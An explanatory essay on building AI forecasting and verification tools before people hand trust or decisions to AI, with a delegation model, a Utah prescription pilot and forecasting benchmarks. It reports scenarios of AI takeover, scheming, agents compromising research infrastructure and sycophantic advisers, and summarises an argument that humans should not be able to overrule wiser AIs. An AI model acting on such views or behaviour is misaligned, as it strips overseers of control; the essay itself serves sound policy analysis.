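# Building AI Tools for Better Judgment Before Delegating High-Stakes Decisions to AI

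## What is decided when people delegate to AI

An epistemic tool is a system that helps people find out what is true, foresee consequences or reason together. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing serious harm from AI, propose building such tools from AI models early enough for people to use them when deciding how much authority to give more powerful AI.

Three kinds of tool matter here. A forecasting tool estimates how likely something is. For example, it might search the news and return a 35% probability that a parliament will pass a bill by June. A deliberation tool helps a group reason its way to a position. It might take the written opinions of two hundred residents on a new road and draft a statement that most of them would sign. A verification tool checks a claim against something independent of whoever made it. It might open every source a report cites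 and flag any that do not support the report's claims.

Delegation means letting an AI system do work or make decisions that people no longer check one by one. People who delegate are deciding that their belief about how often the system goes wrong is good enough to act on. A lawyer who has a model draft contracts and then reads every line has delegated very little. If the lawyer reads only one contract in twenty, they have delegated the other nineteen and are relying on their belief about the model's error rate.

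### Trust handoff and decision handoff

In a trust handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do grave harm and rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make decisions on their own, either formally or because the people nominally in charge approve whatever the systems recommend.

Small trust handoffs and decision handoffs happen every day. A programmer who has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write most of a codebase makes a small trust handoff if the model is skilled enough to hide a security hole that the programmer would never find. The programmer is probably fine, because the model probably won't hide one. The same programmer makes a small decision handoff when they stop choosing how to organize the files, state only the goal, and press tab to accept each suggestion that doesn't look absurd at a glance.

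The usual illustrations of large handoffs come from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario's September 2027, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 run across the data centers of a fictional company, OpenBrain. Agent-4 is better than any human at coding and hacking, has worked on its own network security, advises the leadership, and now has the job of designing its successor. If it is disloyal, OpenBrain has no way to stop it. This is a trust handoff, even though humans still approve the strategy. One branch of the story shows a decision handoff by July 2028. Superintelligent AIs formally obey a human Oversight Committee, but in practice they negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart, and the committee raises no objection because every earlier objection ended with the AI patiently explaining why the committee was wrong.

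A board hiring a chief executive faces the same two risks. The person it hires may lie to the board and be impossible to fire, or may be honest and willing to step down when asked, yet still lead the organization in a direction the board never wanted.

Critics object that the line between handing off and not handing off is blurred. A firm's employees could wreck it tomorrow if they all agreed to, and its shareholders spend little time watching them, yet hardly anyone would call owning shares a trust handoff. These critics find it more useful to ask how much oversight remains, how good the checks are, and whether power sits with one AI or with several that compete. They seem right that there may never be a day when anyone could say the handoff took place, so a prediction such as "trust handoff in 2028" is hard to score unless its author states a threshold. The objection applies less when the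 terms are used to examine one particular step. Someone deciding to stop reading the code is still helped by asking separately whether the system could do serious harm unnoticed and whether anyone would still overrule it.

### Full deference

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the far end of the scale. Deferring there means having AIs do virtually all of the work of developing more capable and aligned successors (roughly, ones that faithfully pursue what people want from them), managing outside risks such as rival AI projects and terrorist misuse, and making strategic decisions. Deference is full when people use and trust the AIs for everything and would be in trouble if the AIs turned out to be badly misaligned. Full deference is both a trust handoff and a decision handoff. Both come in degrees,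 and Greenblatt expects deference on particular tasks to become important well before anyone defers on everything.

AIs in that position would need to be wise and competent as well as free of bad intentions. By wise, Greenblatt's essay means having good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent, and the competence it asks for is in messy, conceptually confusing work that people can't easily check. A coding agent can learn from thousands of failed tests, but the choice between slowing down and pressing on can't be repeated a thousand times to see how it turns out. This lack of feedback makes such judgment hard to train and to test. Greenblatt allows that evaluating AIs for it may be difficult even where improving them is possible.

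Greenblatt argues for preparing to defer to AIs because avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive and then infeasible as AI systems improve. Greenblatt also warns that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be much better. The hope is that the first AIs need only be good enough to make the next ones wiser and better aligned, with each generation doing the same for its successor. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month, Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs manage the risks at above 90%, with a question mark. Most of the difficulty is in getting that good start. The essay also mostly assumes that someone has separately dealt with scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned while pursuing its own aims.

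### What AI companies delegate now

No AI company has announced anything close to full deference, but AI is quickly taking on more of the work of building the next AI. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of assignments to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of assignments to write the code that runs and serves finished models.

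These figures don't measure ability alone. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign, and if they have learned which tasks suit an agent, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. Researchers may also read the results of tasks that needed no help along the way, so 46% is not the share of work that nobody checks.

People still make the larger decisions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that staff set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. In November, the company said that "humans are still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run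 checks* (2026). OpenAI nonetheless aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It says it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little human help.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This speed limit, meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, is one of five elements of the legislation he outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, and a general pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei opposes stopping or pausing development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful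 AI first. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the proposal's effect using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the proposal as a step forward but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the inadequacy of 14 days nearly beyond words.

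These critics judge the wait by how much it would slow AI development, and it does seem unlikely to slow it much. But it would also give a company two or three months to inspect a finished model before using it to help develop the next one. The usefulness of those months depends on what people can learn about the model in that time, which is one reason to want good epistemic tools beforehand.

### A small delegation: acne prescriptions in Utah

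On October 5, 2026, a one-year pilot began in Utah in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. The state can allow this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with an industry's regulator to adjust how a rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The delegation is narrow. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a system that serves only adults, offers creams and other topical treatments but no pills, and does not cover severe acne. The system works from facial images and structured clinical data and can select only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand.

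Oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a licensed physician approves every prescription before it goes out. This stage is a test under live conditions and hardly counts as delegation by the definition above. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterward, on a daily basis. From then on, physicians review a weekly sample.

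Such gates are more likely to catch frequent mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred, independently each time, and that the physicians never miss one. The chance that it gets through the 100 patients of the first stage without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Over 500 patients, the chance drops below 1%. But if the AI makes a serious mistake with only one patient in a thousand, its chance of getting through 500 patients without one is about 61%. That seems tolerable for acne cream, but it would not be for a drug where the mistake kills the patient.

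Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Clinicians can make the same mistake as the system, so agreement is weaker evidence than a good outcome, and the figure means little unless we know how often two clinicians agree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Slides from the State of Utah report that clinicians agreed with this AI as often as they agreed with each other. The disagreements generally carried mild risk. The changes to the pilot included dropping one drug from the list.

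The Doctronic pilot also drew the sharpest criticism. In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and urged the state to suspend the program (described in the law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Nolla Health, by contrast, worked with the state's medical board before its launch. In May the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that in several pilot designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is accurate, but it fits any delegation, because delegating saves effort only if people eventually review less. The criticism is stronger if the early cases are poor evidence about the later ones. For example, if the first hundred volunteers have milder acne than the people who sign up in the spring, their clean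 record is weaker evidence about those later patients than it appears.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

Whoever approves a delegation to AI needs to know the same four things, whether the decision is about an acne cream or about letting an AI design its successor.

- Whether the system is fit for the task. The gap between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's figures is a warning against asking whether a system is good in general. The job is also getting harder at the top end: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

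- What follows if it is not fit. In Utah the likely cost of a poor choice is some irritated skin and a few wasted months. Greenblatt warns that a bad initial deference could lead directly to catastrophe. An error rate that is acceptable in the one case tells a decision-maker almost nothing about the other.

- Whether the step can be reversed. Utah's agreement runs out after twelve months unless the parties extend it. Inside an AI company the matter is less clear. OpenAI did pause some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it then restricted work with one powerful model, Astra, other models took up about 85% of the computing capacity this released in the training work it analyzed. People also come to depend on what they have delegated. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median OpenAI researcher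 would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

- Who bears the risk. Utah's contract with Nolla Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the other parties, expressly withholds the state's endorsement. Users who suffer physical harm keep their legal remedies under any law that the agreement does not waive. Even so, the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises open questions under federal law, including whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. The patients in Utah at least signed up for the app. Most of the people whom recursive self-improvement would put at risk have no part in the decision, and OpenAI itself writes that whether to proceed must depend in part on "informed democratic choices".

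## The case for building the tools first, with a simple model

AI tools might help a decision-maker find out all four of these things, and companies will probably build them eventually because people will pay for them. The argument for building them early comes from an older idea that people often can't stop a technology from arriving, but may be able to change which of two arrives first.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

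The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The concept is older, as Michael Nielsen (2024) notes.

Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and could make a lot of money, someone will probably develop it, and that a world of many independent powers can't fully enforce a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny robots that can copy themselves in the wild could wipe out humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. So they should hold back the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For nanotechnology, that means deploying defenses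 before many independent powers have the weapons.

The paper also seems to suggest that, of two dangerous technologies, the one that would do more to reduce the other's risks should come first. Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology because a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up defenses against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

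How this rule applies to epistemic tools and powerful AI is less obvious. Powerful AI would presumably help a great deal by making excellent forecasting and verification tools, but those tools would come too late to inform the decision to build the powerful AI or to trust it. Bostrom also favored the early development of technologies that "make us smarter individually and collectively", which comes close to describing epistemic tools.

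Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They cite low-emission technology, which societies have pushed forward to limit climate change, as a precedent. They recommend looking for technologies that defend against a risky technology, make it safer, or replace it. This requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and someone to be able to change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Good forecasting tools would help with the foresight, and so with differential development in general. But this is somewhat circular, because a funder has to pick the right forecasting tools without having them yet.

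Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political aim to the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wrote that delaying technology is very harmful, but that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right directions. Solar panels, for example, improved so much because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. Buterin called his position d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and "acc" stands for acceleration. It favors technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority.

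A follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), lists two technologies that help communities make good judgments. One is prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as probabilities. The other is pol.is, an online platform that maps where a large group agrees and disagrees. Buterin wants such tools decentralized because a central authority can be wrong. His example is the World Health Organization, which he says failed for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. A single AI forecaster that every government trusted could cause the same kind of failure.

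The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. If human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, they said, there isn't enough time to build all these good things, so someone also has to slow down the bad ones. Buterin conceded much of this. He would support legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI that causes harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. So even a leading advocate of speeding up the good things doubts that speeding them up is enough when time is short.

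### Why a few months might be enough

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied this reasoning to uses of AI itself in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, an essay published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Epistemic tools are one of three groups of applications they want to speed up. The others are tools that help groups coordinate, such as automated negotiators, and tools aimed at a specific danger, such as automated safety research.

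Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt concede that nobody is likely to bring an important AI application forward by decades, because companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible. An obviously profitable application may arrive a few weeks or months sooner, and one that is hard to picture or that few customers would pay for may arrive many months or even years sooner. But when AI is improving quickly, its abilities can change a lot in a few months, so a small speed-up might let a protective capability arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to guard against.

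Suppose that AI systems able to run a whole AI research program would arrive in March 2028, and a tool able to judge whether they are fit for the job would arrive in May. Bringing the tool forward by three months would put it first. If the tool would have arrived in January anyway, or not until 2029, the three months wouldn't change the order. The speed-up changes the order only if the tool would otherwise arrive less than three months after the dangerous capability. If the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before that capability to a year after it, the probability of this is 3/24, or 12.5%.

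The essay names several ways to get such a speed-up:

- A funder can pay for data that AI developers lack, such as a collection of identified errors in past decisions, or for a reliable way to grade a tool's answers.
- Engineers can build scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it steps, searches and tools for a task. The next model may make this work obsolete, but it can still be worth doing if it improves the tool during a critical period.
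- As AI takes over more research, the people who control computing power can spend more of it on protective applications.
- Some tools mainly need users. A better interface, a trusted brand or an institution that is ready to adopt the tool may help more than better AI.

Slowing down a profitable technology also requires many parties to agree, because if one company holds back, another can step in, whereas speeding one up takes only one successful developer. Speeding up beneficial applications also meets less resistance, according to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), because almost everyone will accept it, while many people are earnestly trying to build powerful technology and would resist a delay. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt still see a place for slowing down risky applications, but think it less promising. They suggest that perhaps 30% of the people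 working on existential risk should already focus on speeding up useful applications.

The argument for building the tools seems right, but it is weaker when applied to using them. Anyone may release a good forecasting system, but nobody outside an AI company can make its board consult one before letting an AI design its successor. The freedom to act alone also helps those speeding up dangerous capabilities, who have far more money than those building the tools.

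A head start also may not last, for several reasons given in Forethought's appendices. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or may invest less in an application once a charity is paying for it. Later AI may be able to reproduce the work almost for free, and a new generation of models may make it irrelevant. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore prefer tools that the market neglects, work that will take AI longer to automate because it needs human input or slow experiments, and products that stay useful when models change, such as good datasets.

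### Which kind of AI comes first

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (December 2025) applies the same thinking to the whole sequence of changes that AI might bring. It describes three possible paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement, and institutions much like today's suddenly face superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents speed up growth and research across many fields, and people learn to live with them by trial and error. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before the most autonomous systems arrive. People would then understand their situation better than anyone can today, and large groups might be able to deliberate together.

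Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous and suggests people could make it less likely by speeding up other uses of AI. It is more confident that the order matters than it is about which order to expect. It warns that the epistemics-first path could also go badly, because AI systems built into platforms and institutions could mislead or manipulate the people who rely on them.

A year later, OpenAI's agents have begun to automate AI research, so it is too late to build epistemic tools before any of that work is automated. The tools could still come before the later stages of automation, when people no longer set the priorities or decide what to deploy.

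The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI can do the most for safety in a "sweet spot" of capability. In this range, the best AI systems can radically improve people's ability to build AI safely, assess its risks and hold back its development where necessary, but they have no way of disempowering humanity, given the precautions people have taken. The strategy is to reach this range, stay in it for as long as possible, have the AIs do the useful work they are capable of, and hope that a great deal of this work leaves things much better. If people can tolerate only a limited slowdown, this is a good time for it, because the AIs would be less helpful during an earlier pause and could take over during a later one.

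Carlsmith is not sure that anyone will benefit from a sweet spot. There may not be one, because AIs that can help this much may already be able to take over. Development may pass through the sweet spot too quickly, or people may fail to get good safety work out of AIs that could do it. AI may also become good at advancing AI research long before it becomes good at the work that safety needs. Investing early in epistemic tools is partly an attempt to shorten that delay. It helps that different kinds of work may have different sweet spots. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that helping people coordinate may take less capable AI than doing alignment research. Forecasts can also be scored, which gives developers something concrete to train on.

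But Carlsmith doubts that people focused on safety should try to improve society's knowledge and wisdom in general, because this would affect the risk of losing control of AI too diffusely. This suggests that there is a stronger case for spending safety funding on a tool for judging one particular delegation than on a better encyclopedia. A reader of the essay also objected that each AI developer has its own level of capability and its own limit to what it can handle safely, while everyone's survival depends on all of them. One company may stop in its sweet spot while another keeps advancing past its own. Carlsmith replied that he knew of such complications and had left them out to keep the framework simple.

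Ben Goldhaber, who has written about wise AI advisers, imagines powerful but not superhuman AIs that analyze policies, simulate outcomes and advise decision-makers throughout society. He predicts that if what people were doing was likely to cause an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI), sound advisers would notice and advise against it. People with good reason to trust the advisers could then coordinate in response to the warning.

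Goldhaber also describes how this could fail. AI companies have an incentive to train their models not to voice concerns about AI development. An adviser may tell its users what they want to hear. And if different groups listen to different advisers, the cautious groups may hold back while the others race ahead.

His prediction also assumes that the danger would be visible. A sound adviser gives an accurate probability given its evidence, but if nobody yet knows how to tell whether a new model is aligned, the adviser may not know either. It might honestly report a 10% chance of disaster, which some people would take as a reason to stop and others as a reason to go ahead. Which of them is right depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

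### A model of one decision

The model covers a single decision about whether to delegate a task to an AI system, which is fit for the task with probability q. Delegating gains B if the system is fit and loses L if it is not. Waiting yields 0. Without a tool, delegating therefore yields qB − (1 − q)L on average.

Suppose the probability q that the system is trustworthy is 0.9, the benefit B of delegating to a trustworthy system is 1, and the loss L from delegating to an untrustworthy one is 20. Delegating without checking then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so a sensible decision-maker waits, even though the system is probably trustworthy.

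Now add a tool that examines the system and either passes it or fails it. The tool passes fit systems at rate s and unfit ones at rate f, its false-pass rate. Someone who delegates after a pass and waits after a fail can expect

qsB − (1 − q)fL.

If s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, this comes to 0.81 − 0.20 = 0.61. Since the alternative was to wait and get 0, the tool is worth 0.61.

If f is 0.5, the result is 0.81 − 1.00 = −0.19. Following this tool is worse than waiting, so the decision-maker should ignore it, which means the tool has no value. The two terms are equal when 2f = 0.81, so the threshold is f = 0.405.

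A tool can be informative without being useful for a decision. With these stakes, delegating makes sense only if the probability that the system is fit is above 95.2% (20/21). A pass from the better tool raises that probability from 90% to 98.8%, while a pass from the worse one raises it only to 94.2%, just below the threshold.

The 40% limit on the false-pass rate falls as the possible loss grows. If L is 200, f has to be below about 4%, and if L is 2,000, below about 0.4%. A tool that is good enough for deciding whether an AI should do a firm's bookkeeping may be useless for deciding whether an AI should design its successor. The calculation also works only if the decision-maker knows f. Someone who thinks f is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 will delegate when they should have waited, and would have been better off without the tool.

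### When someone else bears the loss

So far, the decision-maker has counted the whole loss. Suppose instead that a company would bear only 5 of the 20 and outsiders would bear the rest. Delegating without a tool then yields 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the company, so it goes ahead, even though the result for everyone combined is still −1.1. The company could judge every probability correctly, agree with its critics about every fact, and still delegate. So would anyone whose share of the loss would be less than 9.

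The company might still want the better tool. Following it would raise the company's yield from 0.4 to 0.76, because it would avoid most of the bad cases and give up few of the good ones. The combined result for everyone would improve from −1.1 to 0.61, a gain of 1.71. That is nearly three times what the tool is worth to someone who would otherwise have waited.

But the company won't want every tool that would be good for everyone else. Suppose a stricter tool passes only 40% of fit systems and, as before, 10% of unfit ones. Following the tool gives the company 0.31, less than the 0.4 it gets without one, so the company ignores it. If the company followed it, the overall result would be 0.16 instead of −1.1. Better information won't fix this, but the liability rules that Buterin favors might, because they would make the company bear more of the loss of 20.

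### When early funding is worth it

A good tool may still be a poor thing to fund early. It might have arrived in time anyway, or decision-makers might ignore it, or the work on it might speed up dangerous AI. Early funding is worthwhile only if

a × u × V > k.

Here a is the chance that early funding gets the tool ready in time when it otherwise would not be. u is the chance that the tool, once ready, governs the decision, and V is the tool's value when it does. k is the expected harm from capability spillover, meaning progress in general AI ability that comes from work on the tool.

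If a is 0.2, u is 0.3 and V is 0.61, the benefit is about 0.037. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, including the gains and losses, so they are only illustrative. The values of a and k are especially uncertain because the same work can speed up the development of both the tools and the systems they are meant to judge. The value of u depends on whether people act on advice they don't like.

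Even so, a good tool can lose most of its value along the way. In this model, only 6% of the original 0.61 is left. Because the possible loss is 20, spillover that raised the chance of that loss by just 0.18 percentage points, about 1 in 550, would cancel the remaining benefit. Supporters of the strategy therefore can't dismiss spillover just because it is small.

The benefit could also be larger, because one tool may inform many decisions, while its developers may cause most of the spillover only once, when they build it. Over ten decisions like this one, the benefit would be about 0.37. V is also larger when the tool restrains someone who would otherwise delegate blindly, such as the company above, but such people are probably less likely to let a tool stop them. If V rises to 1.71 and u falls to 0.1, the benefit is about 0.034, almost the same as before. So whether a tool is for cautious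 people or reckless ones may not matter much to a funder.

### If waiting is costly

The model has so far left out the harm that waiting can do. A rival may pull ahead in the meantime, or a problem that AI could have solved may get worse. Such competition is part of Greenblatt's case for preparing to defer to AIs.

The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI programs to make both kinds of mistake, handing off trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and handing off decisions too late. There might then be an awkward period in which superhuman AIs control their own data centers and could take over if they wanted to, while the humans in the loop mostly get in the way of solving urgent problems. The group is not confident about this, and it says such a period might make sense if the AIs are honest but have somewhat different goals from ours.

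A waiting cost of 1.2 changes the example considerably.

| What the decision-maker does | Yield if waiting is free | Yield if waiting costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | −1.20 |
| Delegates without a tool | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Follows a tool with f = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Follows a tool with f = 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.36 |

Without a tool, delegating blindly is now slightly better than waiting, so critics of delay are right that insisting on waiting is a mistake given these numbers. But the good tool has become more valuable. It fails 18% of systems, and waiting in those cases lowers the average payoff from following the tool by 0.22, to 0.39. The best alternative without the tool yields −1.1, so the tool is worth 1.49, compared with 0.61 when waiting was free. Even the tool with a false-pass rate of 0.5, which was worthless before, is now worth 0.74, because it stops half of the unfit systems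 that the decision-maker would otherwise have let through.

The good tool is worth most when the loss from waiting is 1.1, the point at which someone without the tool would find waiting and delegating equally good. Above that, its value slowly declines. Once the loss exceeds 9.5, people should delegate even to a system that has failed the test, so the tool is useless again. Between those extremes, the loss from waiting is a reason to have the tools sooner, but it also means that people will not wait for a tool that is still a year away.

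In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that never handing off would do much more harm. He thinks AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they reflect on ethics and revise their values in response to good arguments. Such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. Humans have often made terrible moral errors and might do so again on a vast scale, for example by ignoring the suffering of digital minds.

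Adelstein doubts that AI advice would be enough to prevent this. If a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals matters a great deal, they would probably ignore it. Letting humans overrule wiser AIs would be like giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. This argument challenges Goldhaber's hope that people would coordinate around a sound warning, though people may be more willing to listen to a warning about their own survival than to advice to make sacrifices for animals.

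However, the essay is mainly about whether to hand off, and much less about when. A year's delay would lose only about a year of the good future Adelstein hopes for, unless it made a handoff less likely ever to happen, which does worry him. He also wants a good deal of evidence first that the AIs are not scheming, are good at philosophy, are willing to change their values, have stable preferences and are intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and people should have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI. Anyone who tried to check all this would want good epistemic tools, so he and the people who want to build them disagree less than it first appears.

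Some of these conditions may be very hard to check. In a conversation with Adelstein that Forethought published, Fin Moorhouse was skeptical that AIs can evaluate their own philosophical progress as reliably as the plan requires. People may also be unable to recognize philosophy better than their own. Nobody would then know the model's f for a test of philosophical judgment, and as the harm from waiting grew, people would be under more pressure to delegate based on a test they can't assess.

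If a handoff happens early, Adelstein would like a legal process through which humans could take back control. That would lower the loss, L. If L fell from 20 to 8, even blind delegation would come out slightly ahead, at 0.1. But such a process protects people mainly against an honest AI with poor judgment, since a deceptive one with enough power could refuse to step down.

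## AI forecasting and the questions a delegation decision asks

The model of a delegation decision uses probabilities, such as the chance that a system is fit for its task, and an AI forecasting tool can supply them. It is also the easiest epistemic tool to grade, because anyone can compare a forecast with the outcome once it is known.

### How an AI forecaster works

Cassi AI runs one of the most accurate forecasting systems. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, describes how it worked in early 2026. Suppose someone asks it whether a parliament will pass a bill by June. The system first generates sub-questions, which might include how many votes the government has and how long similar bills took, and writes search queries for them. It retrieves recent material from the web and discards anything irrelevant or stale. Each model in an ensemble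 of language models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in that version) then reads what is left and gives a forecast with its reasoning. Another model reads the reasoning and produces a final probability, say 35%.

If a question comes from a prediction platform and the final probability is far from the market price, a model reviews the disagreement and may change the forecast.

A forecaster can also be much simpler. The AI company xAI gave its model Grok the question and some search tools, had it produce eight forecasts, and averaged them. At the time, this did as well as Cassi's pipeline. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own basic bots a one-page prompt with instructions to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also instructs the bots to give the status quo extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the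 time", which is good advice for most questions but perhaps not for questions about AI.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. If the parliament passes the bill, the 35% forecast scores (0.35 − 1)² = 0.4225. If it doesn't, the forecast scores 0.35² = 0.1225. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

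The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is t, a forecaster who says p has an expected score of t(1 − t) + (p − t)². The first term comes from the event's own unpredictability, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero only when p equals t.

But the Brier score squares errors, so it penalizes small ones very lightly, even though a small error can reverse a decision to delegate. Two forecasters can therefore have almost the same score and give opposite advice. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 97% chance that an AI system is fit when the true chance is 90%. The penalty for this error is 0.07², or about 0.005. With the stakes used earlier, a gain of 1 against a loss of 20, delegating makes sense only above 95.2%, so a decision-maker who believes the forecast will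 delegate and lose 1.1 on average.

### Where accuracy stands

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison between AI and the best human forecasters. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions. According to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, half are "dataset questions" that a program generates from public statistics (for example, whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average). The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms (for example, whether a human will step on Mars by 2030). All the questions are about the future, so the answers can't be in any model's training data.

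The human standard is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy. In October 2025 that median had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Both scores are adjusted for question difficulty because the people and the model had answered different questions. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026.

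AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them in preliminary results.

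A high p-value doesn't prove equality, since a test with too little data can also produce one. The institute said the results fit parity better than AI superiority but could shift as more questions resolve. It also said it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It planned a new round for the fall of 2026, but no results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

Metaculus makes a more direct comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compares the two teams. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question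 in summer 2026, but with a p-value of 0.935, this is no evidence of a difference between the teams.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then closed nearly the whole gap with the professionals by the next comparison. In the spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

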